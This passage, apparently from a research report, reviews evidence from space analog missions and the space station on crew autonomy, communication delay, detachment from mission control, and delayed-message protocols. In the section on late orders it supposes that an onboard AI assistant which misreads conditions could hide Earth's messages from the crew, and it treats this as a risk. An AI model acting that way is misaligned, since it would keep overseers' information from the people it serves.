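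After the change, the crew reported better moods and more control over their own work. They met the mission's goals, and their overall performance was about the same. The controllers reported more anxiety and more confusion about their role, which is understandable because they had previously written the schedule and now had to wait to learn what was in it.

These results can't show whether the crew's freedom or the delay made the difference, because both began in the same week. Autonomy may have improved the men's mood a lot while the delay worsened it a little. Or they may have enjoyed the delay because it stopped controllers from interrupting them. The controllers' confusion could equally have come from losing the schedule or from losing live conversation. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to test both crews that make their own plans and crews that follow plans made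 on the ground, each with and without a delay.

The order of the two periods also complicates the comparison, because the five weeks of high autonomy came at the end, when the men could look forward to getting out. Five weeks is also short compared with the months that later crews have spent planning their own days.

More autonomy didn't suit all the men equally, which the averages don't show. Self-rated performance rose among the four Russians and fell among the two Europeans on all four measures, and the Europeans' mood worsened more. Because one group had only two people, this could be a difference between individuals rather than nationalities.

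Kanas, Saylor and colleagues (2010), in *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments*, found much the same pattern in an undersea habitat, an Arctic base and the pilot phase of Mars-500. Crews were generally in a better mood when they planned much of their own work, and mission control staff reported some confusion. The Mars-500 data appear to come from the same six men, so the paper adds only two new settings.

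More recent evidence suggests that controllers' difficulties extend beyond mood to performance. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) describes an exploratory study of controllers during a 21-day analog mission. The controllers completed all of their tasks when communication was in real time, but only 16.7 percent when there was a delay of 20 minutes each way. If a crew and its software take over the urgent decisions, the people on Earth need a new role that they can carry out at that distance, so that they aren't left responsible for a mission they can't run.

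### Crews that tell Earth less

A crew can also drift away from mission control without open conflict. The IBMP researcher Vadim Gushin and his colleagues call this "detachment". *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes a detached crew as one that resists mission control's recommendations and makes decisions based on its own knowledge, values and priorities.

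In Mars-500, the crew told mission control less and less about their needs and problems and made more decisions by themselves. They had learned that they could solve problems without harming the mission. But controllers now understood the situation on board less well and sometimes couldn't make effective decisions or give practical advice. The pattern was clearest during and after a simulated loss of all communication. When neither side could get a quick answer, each began to act on assumptions about the other, and both became less satisfied with their contact.

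This makes the fall in reported conflicts after the landing harder to interpret. The men may have got on better with mission control, or they may have stopped raising the subjects that led to arguments. The questionnaire would show the same fall either way.

IBMP later used the same chambers for SIRIUS, a series of simulated flights to the Moon with crews of men and women. The main evidence comes from a 120-day mission in 2019 with three women and three men. The organisers imposed a communication delay of five minutes each way, far longer than on a real flight to the Moon. Supolkina and colleagues measured detachment by counting messages, sorting the crew's statements into categories such as "problems" and "requests", and using software to analyse facial expressions and voices.

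The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week by the end. Talk of problems, requests and time also became less frequent. As in Mars-500, contact picked up briefly around the landing. The delay was a constant five minutes from day 11 to day 108, so a growing delay can't explain the decline, though the start of the delay may have contributed.

The telephone records are more revealing, because the crew could call without delay during the first and last ten days. They made 320 calls in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total, and 34 in the last ten, lasting an hour and 17 minutes. The average call lasted about two minutes in both periods. The crew called about a tenth as often after the delay ended as before it began, which is some evidence that habits of contact do not return as soon as a delay ends. It isn't conclusive, because a new crew has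 many more questions than one that has run the same equipment for four months.

The crew's facial expressions and voices are less helpful because neither can show whether a crew member has stopped trusting mission control. Three crew members showed less emotion on video as the mission went on, and two showed more. Voices became higher and louder when the communication delay began, which may be a sign of strain.

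Supolkina and colleagues partly favour a harmless explanation, that people who have settled in and mastered their equipment need less help and company from outside, but they also raise the possibility of mental fatigue. An earlier study of the 105-day crew suggests that the explanation may differ from person to person. In *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission*, Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2012) analysed the men's daily written reports during the five weeks of high autonomy. Some men became more active and independent, and their ratings of mood and activity rose. Others continued what the researchers call "closing the communication channel", and their ratings were considerably lower. A short message can therefore come from someone who is coping well or someone who is struggling.

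Crews elsewhere have also come to say less to mission control. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) reviewed 72 sources on teams in space simulations, Antarctic stations and similar settings. Where data were available, commanders' written messages to mission control became shorter over time.

Detachment makes a crew harder to oversee from Earth, because controllers depend on the commander's willingness to report. An onboard assistant could automatically send a record of its advice and the crew's response, so controllers would depend less on what a tired crew chose to mention. But the crew might not welcome this. If they already felt watched, they might stop consulting the assistant about anything they didn't want Earth to see.

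### Displaced tension or real disagreement

Crews' anger at mission control has two common explanations. One is that the crew is angry about something else. Six people who can't escape each other have good reason to keep the peace, so they take out their frustration on distant controllers, which psychologists call displacement or transference. The other explanation is that the crew has a real complaint about the work. The distinction matters because a more considerate controller might help with displaced anger, but a bad schedule needs changing.

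The crew had 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 among themselves. Displacement, in which a crew redirects its internal tension toward outsiders, could explain the difference, but so could the fact that mission control assigned the work.

In *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (2023), Supolkina, Shved and colleagues looked for displacement in real flights. They sorted about 165,000 statements that 15 Russian cosmonauts made to mission control from the International Space Station. On days with a heavy workload, the average number of coded statements per cosmonaut rose from 6.3 to 14.8. Complaints rose from 0.35 to 1.24 and confrontational statements from 0.13 to 0.59. Both grew faster than the total, so the increases weren't only a result of the cosmonauts talking more.

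The researchers interpret much of this as displaced stress, but busy days also bring broken equipment, tight deadlines and questionable instructions. The same study describes real grievances. Some cosmonauts objected that mission control was using their time inefficiently and made counterproposals, and experienced crews wanted more independence than the ground would give them. These cosmonauts could talk to Earth almost instantly, so this kind of conflict can arise without a communication delay.

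The landing in Mars-500 provides a rough test of the explanations. If the men were taking out general unhappiness on mission control, conflicts should have peaked when they were most unhappy. *During the Long Way to Mars*, a study whose first author was one of the six crew members, draws on crew interviews and his own log. The men were enthusiastic for the first two or three months, then bored and low. Things generally improved as the landing approached, and the new tasks gave them energy. Afterwards the monotony returned. So conflict seems to have peaked during one of the better stretches, when the men were busy with work that mission control was directing. This favours real disagreement only weakly, because the landing was stressful as well as exciting and the peak consists of six reports.

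*Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Verhoeven, Kramer and Shuffler, 2022) gives a more specific account of how such disagreements arise, based on interviews with ten current and former NASA personnel, including astronauts, flight controllers and a flight director. In one case, a crew asked to use a valuable resource on board to solve a problem. Ground control refused because it "didn't want to take the risk" of using it up unnecessarily. The interviewee who described the case said the crew was looking at the issue tactically and ground control strategically.

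Both sides in a dispute like this can be reasonable. Suppose fitting the last spare pump would save a crew 20 hours of repair work. Controllers estimate a 10 percent chance that another pump will fail later, and that without a spare the crew would then lose 500 hours. The expected loss from using the spare now is 50 hours, so the controllers want to keep it. But the crew may know that the repair is harder than the controllers think, or that everyone is too exhausted to do it safely. Each side has information the other lacks, and a long delay slows the exchange.

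An onboard assistant with the failure rates and the list of spares could immediately explain the strategic case to the crew. That might prevent some bad decisions, but it might also make the crew see the assistant as mission control's representative on board, particularly if engineers on Earth had chosen how it weighs future needs against present ones.

The way controllers refuse a request can cause a second conflict. Interviewees recalled crews that questioned a task and were told, in effect, "Nope. Follow the timeline". One crew got a task changed only after its members jointly complained through every channel they had. One interviewee described the ground as "a collective monster that is not sensitive to our needs". Another had accepted decisions without agreeing with them because the crew knew who had made them. This suggests that crews accept being overruled more easily when they know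 the person responsible, which would be a reason to train crews and controllers together before launch. All ten interviewees saw trouble in teams that lack a shared identity, but they volunteered for the study and were recalling past events, so we can't tell from their accounts how often it happens.

Displacement and real disagreement can occur together. An exhausted crew member, for example, may be rude about a schedule that really is too full. Controllers who have learned about displacement risk mistaking every complaint for it.

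The last crew of Skylab, NASA's first space station, had a complaint of this kind. NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* uses transcripts from the time to reject the popular story that the three astronauts went on strike in December 1973 by switching off the radio and taking a day off. On 27 December, the supposed day of the strike, the crew ran medical tests and spent seven and a half hours observing the Sun. The day off was a scheduled rest day after a spacewalk, and the radio silence may have been a misunderstanding about an orbit in which the station was out of range. The strike story goes back to a magazine article and book from 1976 that cited no sources for it, and a Harvard Business School case study later repeated it.

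The legend is based on a real disagreement about workload. Planners had given the new crew a full workload from the start, without the usual weeks to adjust. The astronauts asked repeatedly for a lighter schedule, but for several weeks mission control did not act on their requests. On 30 December the two sides discussed the problem and agreed to protect the crew's days off, leave time between tasks and schedule less work around sleep. The tension over the schedule ended, the crew became much more productive, and the mission exceeded its scientific goals. A better schedule would probably not have helped so much if the astronauts had only been venting.

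That conversation took three ten-minute radio sessions in one evening. With a delay of 20 minutes each way, a single question and its answer would take at least 40 minutes. A crew at Mars would have to raise the same complaints in long recorded messages over several days, unless it already had the authority to cut tasks from its own schedule.

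## HI-SEAS and CHAPEA: crews that plan their own days

Volunteers at the Hawaii Space Exploration Analog and Simulation (HI-SEAS) had much of this authority from the first day. The University of Hawaii ran the simulated Mars missions from 2013 with NASA funding. Crews lived for between four months and a year in a dome 11 metres across, about 2,500 metres up the Mauna Loa volcano. Emails between the crew and the staff outside took 20 minutes each way.

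### Mission Support instead of mission control

*Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?* (Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues, 2018) describes how the first crew organised its work. NASA and outside researchers set compulsory tasks and explained them at the start, but the crew alone decided when to do them. Crew members could also do their own research. The commander sent a report at the end of each day, and the ground staff helped when asked. The project called these staff Mission Support to make clear that they weren't there to direct the crew. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes the arrangement as near-full autonomy, although people outside the crew still chose most of the objectives.

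Astronauts on the space station have far less freedom. In *Human Space Exploration from a Self-Determination Theory Perspective*, Goemaere (2018) recounts a story from Frank De Winne, a Belgian astronaut who commanded the station. During a technical job, he ran into a problem that the written instructions didn't cover. He could see a simple fix but wasn't allowed to try it until the ground approved, which could take several days. The approval process, rather than distance, caused nearly all of that wait. Letting crews make small repairs without approval would save that time at any distance from Earth.

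Planners on the ground may also schedule too little time for tasks because astronauts are reluctant to report overruns. One astronaut's journal, which Goemaere quotes, calls telling the ground that a task overran "an admission of lack of ability". If many astronauts feel this way, planners will keep underestimating. A crew that makes its own plan has less reason to hide how long tasks take.

The HI-SEAS crews had some outside help. *When a Mars Simulation Goes Wrong*, a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, reports that Mission Support got text messages when the dome's power or other vital systems reached dangerous levels. The crew also had an emergency phone that worked without a delay. During one early mission, a crew member unwittingly switched on an internet access point that cut off all contact with Mission Support. The technical lead drove up the mountain and repaired the connection a few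 feet from the dome, working quietly so the crew would not notice.

### Independence and the feeling of freedom

Goemaere's research builds on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that distinguishes independence, which means deciding without outside guidance, from autonomy, which means feeling that one acts by choice (called "felt autonomy" below). A crew can make its own decisions and still feel pressured, or follow instructions willingly. Ground staff can support felt autonomy by offering choices, explaining the reasons for requests and listening to complaints. They can undermine it with pressure, guilt and phrases such as "you must".

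Goemaere and colleagues gave the three women and three men of the first mission a questionnaire every Sunday for the last eight weeks of their four-month stay. The crew used a scale of one to five to rate statements about how autonomous they felt, whether Mission Support had been supportive or controlling, and why they followed instructions. They also rated statements about wanting to defy instructions, being irritated with Mission Support and cooperating with it. Goemaere then repeated the study with the six-person crew of the fourth mission, over 48 weeks of a year-long stay in 2015–16.

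The table shows how much each answer changed, on average, in a week when a crew member's felt autonomy was one point higher. Acceptance of instructions is a composite score on a different scale, so its figures can't be compared with the others.

| Measure | First mission | Fourth mission |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of instructions | +0.87 | +1.78 |
| Wish to defy instructions | −0.71 | −0.20 (could be chance) |
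| Irritation with Mission Support | −0.70 | −0.36 (could be chance) |
| Cooperation with Mission Support | +0.11 (could be chance) | +0.52 |

Felt autonomy is clearly linked only to acceptance of instructions in both crews. The difference between the crews' results for irritation could easily be due to chance, because each estimate is uncertain by about 0.27. The first study's abstract overstates the result for cooperation. It links felt autonomy to "a more fruitful collaboration", but cooperation in that crew barely changed with felt autonomy. It rose in weeks when Mission Support seemed more supportive, by 0.44 for each point of perceived support.

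Support that respected a crew's autonomy was associated with better cooperation in the first crew and a stronger sense of autonomy in both, but it is uncertain whether it caused either. The same six people rated Mission Support, their own feelings and their cooperation on the same evening, and someone who had a good week may rate everything higher. In the fourth mission, the commander also rated the other five each week, which partly avoids this problem. The commander judged people happier and less stressed in weeks when they felt freer, but the link with performance was weak enough to be due to chance. For some of these ratings, the commander gave nearly the same answer every week.

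Controlling the timetable did not guarantee that crews felt free. Felt autonomy fell during the year-long mission, mainly because frustration grew. In the first crew, about three-quarters of the variation in felt autonomy was between people and a quarter was from week to week, so six people with the same formal freedom experienced it quite differently. The fourth crew's written comments suggest that their treatment by Mission Support also mattered. They liked it when Mission Support took an interest in them or went out of its way to help, and they resented being overloaded or ignored.

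In the first HI-SEAS mission, 92 percent of the variation in irritation was from week to week, whereas in Mars-500 two men had reported most of the conflicts. This suggests that the HI-SEAS crew's irritation came more from particular events than from some members being easily annoyed. But in the fourth mission, irritation with Mission Support was lower in weeks when people felt closer to their crewmates. Goemaere sees this as some support for displacement, but notes that trouble with Mission Support could equally have strained relations among the crew.

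### The sixth mission, February 2018

The sixth mission was supposed to last eight months but ended after four days. Earlier crews had six members, but this one had four because the project had removed two people before the start. Brian Shiro, a geophysicist who had worked on HI-SEAS since it began, wanted to wait for replacements, but his colleagues overruled him. After nine days of training, the crew entered the dome on 15 February.

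The crew handled their first emergency well. One night the network failed, which cut off communication and stopped the life support system, but it was back by morning. *A Week on Mars* (Miller, 2019) reports that the commander, the economist Sukjin Han, described this as his first test in the role.

Several cloudy days then left the solar batteries low, and on the morning of 19 February the power was out. The crew's instructions were to go outside and start a propane generator. Lisa Stojanovski, a science communicator, went out with one crewmate while the other two operated a circuit breaker inside, and one of those two got an electric shock. The breaker had no safety panel, and Stojanovski suspects that the person's fingers touched live wiring. The university and NASA were still investigating when *The Atlantic* published its account.

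The crew called the project's on-call doctor several times on the emergency phone, but nobody answered. Han then called 911 to ask for medical advice rather than an ambulance. He says most of the crew, including the injured person, preferred this. Stojanovski thought they needed an ambulance immediately, though Han doesn't remember her objecting. The injured person developed a tight chest and pain behind the shoulder blades. Stojanovski phoned Kim Binsted, the scientist in charge of HI-SEAS, who told the crew to call 911 again, and this time they asked for an ambulance.

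Trainers had assured the crew that the emergency services knew who they were and where to find them, but Stojanovski recalls the dispatcher asking what project she was from. The ambulance came from an Army base and took 43 minutes, partly because of a jammed gate lock. As it pulled up, Stojanovski headed for the door, and by her account Han stopped her because going out would break the simulation. Han says he was partly trying to calm her down, and that he never put the simulation ahead of safety. The hospital kept the injured person for a few hours, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *HI-SEAS Mission VI postponed following a minor accident* (2018).

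The phone worked in real time, so the simulated delay didn't cause any of this. Escalation failed because one doctor didn't pick up and the crew had no second doctor to call. The crew, who had only first-aid training, then had to decide how serious the injury was, and the patient took part in the decision. A rule agreed before the mission, such as calling an ambulance after any electric shock that leaves someone unwell, would have spared them the discussion.

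Han was the commander, but HI-SEAS roles carried no power to compel anyone, and he says he went with the majority. A NASA commander on the way to Mars would have the legal authority to decide alone. Deciding alone would have been quicker, though not necessarily better, because Han's first choice was to ask for advice. The outcome changed because a worried crew member could go past the commander to someone senior and get an answer within minutes. With a long communication delay, the answer could come too late. A Mars crew would therefore need a rule that lets any member start an emergency response without first persuading the others or waiting for Earth.

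Stojanovski afterwards sent Binsted a list of safety concerns. Binsted wanted to resume the mission once the university and NASA approved, but couldn't promise anything before the investigation. Stojanovski withdrew. HI-SEAS did not allow a crew of three, and on 26 February the university announced in *HI-SEAS Mission VI cancelled* (2018) that the mission was over. A volunteer with no formal authority over the mission had in effect ended it by leaving, which nobody on the way to Mars could do.

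Shiro told *The Atlantic* that the decision surprised nobody, because the person who quit had been "a little more timid" during training. Stojanovski disputed this and said she had been the first to volunteer to go outside that morning. Her temperament has no bearing on whether the circuit breaker needed a cover.

### Software that helps a crew make its schedule

The power failure was partly a planning problem. The crew had dimmed the lights, unplugged kitchen appliances and stayed off the treadmill, but Stojanovski guessed that they had still used too much electricity. This can easily happen when several people plan their own work. Suppose the batteries can supply 10 kilowatt-hours before the Sun returns, life support needs 7, and three people each plan a task that uses 1.2. Any two of the tasks would fit, but all three would bring the total to 10.6, which is more than the batteries can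 supply.

Software can do this sum as soon as the third person adds a task. It can also check whether two people need the same equipment, whether someone is scheduled to be in two places at once, and whether a task is scheduled before another that it depends on. But it can check only the limits that someone has entered, and if the forecast wrongly predicts sunshine, a plan that passes every check may still leave the crew without power.

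NASA's Ames Research Center has developed Playbook, a tool that astronauts use to schedule their own work. Marquez (2022), in *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions*, reports that researchers tested it in analog missions and on the space station, and considers these trials a success. The same group has built prototypes of a chat program for delayed messages and of better displays for procedures.

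A trial on the station can show that astronauts can build a workable day with such a tool. It is less informative about Mars, because controllers in Houston can spot and correct a bad plan within seconds. For a Mars mission, the important figure is how many mistakes the crew and the software both miss that would be obvious only to an experienced planner on Earth. If there are few, the crew can send its schedule to Earth just for information, but if there are many, planners on Earth need to review each plan before the crew carries it out.

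Even that review would be fairly easy to fit around the delay. A crew could send the next day's plan before bed, and planners would have most of the night to comment. If no reply came by morning, the crew could go ahead, even during a communications blackout. Scheduling is therefore one of the safer kinds of authority to give a crew, provided they can also change the plan during the day when something breaks.

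### CHAPEA's two years in Houston

NASA has since run two longer simulations of its own, called the Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA). In each, four volunteers lived in a 3D-printed habitat of 158 square metres at the Johnson Space Center for 378 days. The first ran from 25 June 2023 to 6 July 2024, and the second from 19 October 2025 to 31 October 2026.

The first crew carried out simulated walks on Mars, operated robots, maintained the habitat and grew crops. NASA deliberately imposed stresses on them, including limited supplies. In Texas Standard's *Back on ‘Earth’*, the NASA psychologist Suzanne Bell called the mission a tremendous success, partly because the crew had stayed intact throughout. The second crew also finished with all four members. So a crew of four can last a year, but neither mission tested Shiro's worry about what happens when so small a crew loses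 someone.

The second mission nearly matched the worst communication conditions at Mars. Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026) reports message delays of up to 22 minutes each way and a simulated two-week loss of contact. The crew remotely steered a drone and a rover from inside the habitat to survey the ground and collect rocks. James Spicer, the flight engineer, compared the year to life on a submarine, with the crew keeping count of everything down to the dish soap.

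Vanessa Wyche, the director of the Johnson Space Center, said the delays had required "patience, careful planning and greater independence", according to The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026). Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, seemed to draw the opposite lesson, that a Mars crew "requires a highly integrated ground team". Both could be right, because a crew that runs its own days still depends on people who know its equipment and habits well enough to send a useful answer the first time. These were short remarks at the end of the mission, and neither Wyche nor Ellis gave examples.

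Neither Jspace News nor The Straits Times mentions an AI assistant in the habitat or explains who wrote the crew's daily schedule. NASA planned two weeks of tests and debriefs after the second crew came out, but its announcement gave no date for publishing the results. The SIRIUS crew called mission control much less after their communication delay than before it, and CHAPEA's messages from the weeks after its two-week blackout could show whether its crew did the same.

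## Messages across a delay: tests on the space station, under the sea and in HERA

Crews in sealed habitats on Earth know that help is just outside. NASA has also tested a communication delay on astronauts doing real work in orbit. The test was small, with four delayed tasks and a delay of 50 seconds each way.

### Fifty seconds on the space station

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes ten tasks that 3 astronauts and 18 people in mission support did together. Six tasks had normal communication. In the other four, voice, text and video took 50 seconds each way, while telemetry arrived as usual. NASA's operations managers suggested 50 seconds because it would be long enough for the study without putting the station at risk.

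The researchers couldn't give the crew the same ten tasks twice, so the comparison depends on how alike the delayed and undelayed tasks were.

| Kind of work | Normal communication | 50-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Weekly cleaning | Weekly cleaning |
| Repair | Replacing broken equipment that helps keep the station habitable | Replacing broken equipment used in physiology research |
| Cargo | Moving cargo from a supply ship into the station | Loading a supply ship with items for disposal |
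| Other | Three scientific experiments | Spacesuit maintenance |

The group published the effects in a companion paper, and *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025), a review for NASA, summarises them. Ratings of crew well-being and communication quality were significantly lower in the delayed tasks, and both the ratings and the written comments linked the delay to stress and frustration.

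For well-being, the astronauts rated only whether they had been free to do the task in their own way, got along with each other and been able to work without distractions. A lower score could therefore mean that waiting for replies broke their concentration, rather than that they were unhappy. For communication quality, everyone rated whether they had understood the other side and felt understood.

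The astronauts returned 22 questionnaires. Every task involved at least two astronauts, so at least 12 questionnaires were for the six undelayed tasks and at most ten were for the delayed ones. With at most ten answers from three people, one astronaut who hated waiting could move the average a lot. The astronauts also knew which tasks had a delay. Because of concerns in NASA's Astronaut Office, the researchers dropped standard questionnaires on stress, personality and social support, which might have shown who copes best.

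The result is uncertain because the sample was small, but the choice of tasks probably made the effect look smaller than it would be on a hard day. None of the tasks was an emergency, and the astronauts complained that some needed too little conversation for the delay to matter. They wanted future studies to include complex and time-critical work. One asked for a whole day of delay, to see how it feels "when the crew gets behind, and more behind". Thirty questions in a day, each delayed by an extra 100 seconds, would add 50 minutes of waiting.

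### How a delayed exchange goes wrong

Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, and Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology have studied these exchanges in more detail. *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* (2015) describes experiments in which students in neighbouring rooms played astronauts and a NASA engineer. In the scenario, the ship's life support had failed. Each team did one 90-minute session in which messages took five minutes each way and one with no delay. They also had to sort "asteroid samples" and write down readings every five minutes.

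Participants often lost track of which reply belonged to which question. Suppose a reply takes at least 10 minutes to arrive, and an astronaut asks at minute 0 whether to close a valve and at minute 2 whether to switch off a pump. If a message reading "Yes, go ahead" arrives at minute 13, it could answer either question. If it arrives at minute 11, it must be about the valve, because no reply about the pump can arrive before minute 12. But the astronaut can work this out only from a record of when each question was sent, and participants often didn't keep one.

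They also misjudged how long they had been waiting. Mosier says that after about six minutes people began to wonder whether their message had got through, and sent it again. The engineer then has two copies and may answer both. If the answer is "open the valve another quarter turn", an astronaut who follows it twice will open the valve too far.

Messages also cross in transit, so a reply may not reflect a correction or repair the crew has reported since asking. In NASA's 2012 Deep Space Habitat test, too, messages from different speakers overlapped or arrived out of order.

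People talking across a delay may not notice that they have misunderstood each other. NASA sends crews to live in Aquarius, a laboratory on the seabed off Florida, for simulated missions called NEEMO. Braided Communications' *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023) quotes a crew member who went through the recordings after one of these missions. "We were talking past each other", the aquanaut said, explaining that they had taken answers to one question as answers to another. They discovered this only when they analysed the messages afterwards. This is a serious problem for oversight, because people don't escalate misunderstandings they haven't noticed.

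### Labels, times and complete messages

Mosier and Fischer looked at what the better teams did and turned it into a protocol:

1. Label the message with its subject, so that the reply can use the same label.
2. Note when the message leaves and the earliest time a reply could arrive.
3. Put everything the other side needs into one message, to avoid follow-up questions.

A crew with a failed cooling loop and a delay of 20 minutes each way might write:

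> COOLING LOOP A, MESSAGE 3. Sent 14:00. Earliest possible reply 14:40.
>
> We restarted the pump at 13:40, but the ammonia is still getting colder. The valve's reported position matches our command, but we think it is stuck in a different position. We have isolated the heat exchangers and switched off the equipment on the attached list. We have also attached temperatures since 13:30. Which valve test should we run first? If we have no answer by 15:15, we will move the valve through its full range once and record the result.

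The crew can see from the times that they shouldn't send the message again at 14:10. Because the message lists what they have already done, Earth doesn't need to tell them to isolate the heat exchangers. Controllers receive the message at 14:20 and can see from the last sentence, which is an addition to the protocol, that an answer is useful only if they send it by 14:55. They have 35 minutes to work on it, and they know what the crew will do if controllers can't agree on an answer.

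Crews on several missions preferred text for exact information. After five days with a 20-minute delay, the NEEMO 13 team recommended text for anything simple because it leaves less room for interpretation. Voice and video clips worked well for technical explanations but could be distracting and were "packed with psychological meaning", according to Rader, Reagan and colleagues in *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*. In ESA's *Listening to the past and talking to the future*, a member of another NEEMO team suggests also sending complex voice messages as text. The Mars-500 crew liked video because it let them show controllers a broken part. A sensible rule might be to use video for things that are hard to describe and text for instructions the other side must follow exactly.

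### Trained and untrained crews

*Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay* (Mosier and Fischer, 2023) tested the protocols on 24 teams of three, who dealt with simulated life support failures by voice or text. Teams trained in the protocols were less likely to split related information across several messages. They were also better at maintaining common ground, which is each side's knowledge of what the other already knows. But the protocols did not reduce the number of miscommunications.

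The researchers also tried the protocols on NEEMO and in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed habitat at the Johnson Space Center that has also hosted tests of an AI assistant. HERA crews spend 45 days on a simulated voyage, with delays of up to five minutes each way, according to NASA. Trained crews rated their exchanges with mission control about as effective on days with a delay as on days without, while untrained crews rated them considerably worse with a delay.

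The crews gave these ratings themselves, and the laboratory result and the aquanaut's story suggest that trained crews may have found the exchange smoother without understanding each other any better. One person Verhoeven and colleagues interviewed wanted crews and controllers to learn to "raise a yellow flag" when they suspect a disconnect. Before an irreversible action, the crew could also restate the order in their own words and wait for ground control to confirm it. This adds another round trip, so it would suit only decisions that can wait.

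The controllers were less satisfied. In comments that Karasinski and colleagues summarise, apparently about untrained crews, controllers described tasks done improperly, poor compliance with procedures and time-consuming requests for extra help. They also said the delay made it harder to assert themselves over the crew. HERA crew members and others told the reviewers that a delay brought fewer distractions and less micromanagement. Both groups may have been describing the same change. A crew that departs from a procedure may be making a mistake or adapting sensibly to something controllers haven't seen yet, and the comments don't show which was more common.

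Controllers' own work suffers too. In the 21-day mission described in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, controllers with a 20-minute delay left 16.7 percent of their tasks unfinished, including a third of those that involved something going wrong and an eighth of the routine ones. They also made errors on six record forms, compared with one in real time. So a delay seems to make controllers less reliable when the crew is most likely to need them.

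### Warnings and orders that arrive late

A message can reach the spacecraft without reaching the person who needs it. One HERA experiment tested routing, in which people pass a message through the team to its destination. Four in five messages arrived when there was no delay, but only one in five arrived with a delay of 180 seconds.

Long chains make this much worse. For example, if a message needs three hand-offs and each works 93 percent of the time, about four messages in five will arrive, but at 58 percent only about one in five will. An urgent warning from Earth should therefore go straight to the whole crew, or at least to someone who can act on it.

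This conflicts with a common way to protect astronauts on a spacewalk from late instructions. In NASA's BASALT field tests, crews rehearsed Mars science on lava fields. For *Assessing the Acceptability of Science Operations Concepts*, researchers asked participants about an arrangement with two voice channels. Controllers could listen to the astronauts outside but spoke only to those inside, who decided what to pass on. This spares the astronauts outside from hearing advice about a rock they left ten minutes ago, but someone inside has to relay every warning. A sensible exception would be to send safety warnings to everyone.

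HERA crews also ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to what they were doing, according to the interviews in the NASA review. This is often reasonable, but a crew may miss current information that arrives in the same message as old information. If mission control writes "restart the pump, and watch Loop B because its filter is clogging", a crew that restarted the pump an hour ago may stop reading before the warning.

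*Decision Freshness Boundaries Under Delayed Supervision in Lunar Surface Operations* (Figueroa, 2026) proposes the term "decision freshness" for whether delayed input is still valid when someone acts on it. This depends only partly on the message's age. A warning about a manufacturing flaw can still be correct after a week, while an instruction about a moving valve may be wrong after a minute.

Orders from Earth would be safer if the crew could check whether they were still current. An order could give the time of the data behind it, the conditions under which it still applies and a time after which the crew should discard it. It should also explain why the crew is being asked to act. On the space station in 2012, two astronauts carried out procedures written to need no help from the ground. Rader and colleagues list more explanation among the lessons, because a crew that knows the purpose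 of a step can respond better when something unexpected happens. Earth should send warnings separately from orders, so that the crew doesn't discard a valid warning along with an expired order.

An onboard assistant could compare these conditions with current readings and mark an order as out of date, but letting it hide the order would be risky. If the assistant has misread the situation, Earth's message may be the crew's only evidence of the error, and the same error could lead the assistant to hide that message.

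The crew should also answer orders it rejects. Otherwise, controllers can't tell whether the crew has refused the order, has missed it or is too busy to write, and they may repeat it or send a different one.

*Collective Attention in Virtual Teams* (Carter, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for many of these failures, arguing that a delay hurts performance because it stops people from concentrating on the same thing at the same time. The paper's first study tested this with HERA crews, while volunteers at Michigan State University played mission control (Tekip, 2026, *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure*). Shared attention accounted for at least part of the link between delay and poorer performance, and the delay did less harm when people had more experience of the task.

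The second study used a computer model calibrated to imitate such teams. The simulated teams maintained shared attention best when they combined experience with simple messages and shared leadership. The case for simple messages and shared leadership comes from the model, so it is weaker than the case for practising together. Simplicity also conflicts with the advice to put everything into one message. Keeping each message to one subject is probably the best compromise, because the message can then be complete without being hard to follow.

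### Planning work around the wait

On three undersea missions in 2014 and 2015, NASA planned simulated spacewalks so that the crew rarely had to stop and wait for advice from Earth. *NEEMO 18-20* (Chappell, Graff and colleagues, 2016) describes the method, which NASA tried with delays of 5 and 10 minutes each way. The divers first surveyed a site and marked possible samples. They did other work while the images travelled to a science team on shore, then came back to collect the samples the scientists had chosen. If no advice had arrived by then, they followed the plan made before the dive.

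The crews of the first two missions called this "totally acceptable". But the scientists' replies on those missions were written in advance, so nobody had to analyse anything. On the third mission, a real team had five minutes to study the images and choose, but took at least ten. With a five-minute delay, advice due 15 minutes after the survey would arrive after 20 minutes or more. The scientists spent much of the time searching helmet video for a usable picture, a job that software could probably speed up.

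The scientists preferred to have no fixed time limit and to answer just before the crew needed the advice. This worked mainly because the divers were nearly always behind schedule. But the scientists thought that with more time to think, they would probably ask for more samples, which would put the crew further behind.

Planning of this kind is much harder in an emergency. On NEEMO 16, a crew completed all its normal activities with a 50-second delay, though sometimes less well. The team also staged two emergencies with delays of 5 and 10 minutes, and communication with the ground "significantly broke down" in both. The longer delays may explain part of the difference, but a crew can't do useful work while it waits if it needs the answer first.

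### Fewer wrong repairs and calmer advice

In a 2014 laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took significantly longer to repair failed systems under a delay, mostly when communicating by voice. But the data suggested that they made more incorrect repairs when there was no delay. Perhaps people are more likely to check their first idea before trying it when they have to wait for an answer. If so, a crew with time to spare could get the same benefit by agreeing to pause before a repair that would be hard to undo. When the time to harm is short, the slower repair could do more harm than the extra accuracy would prevent.

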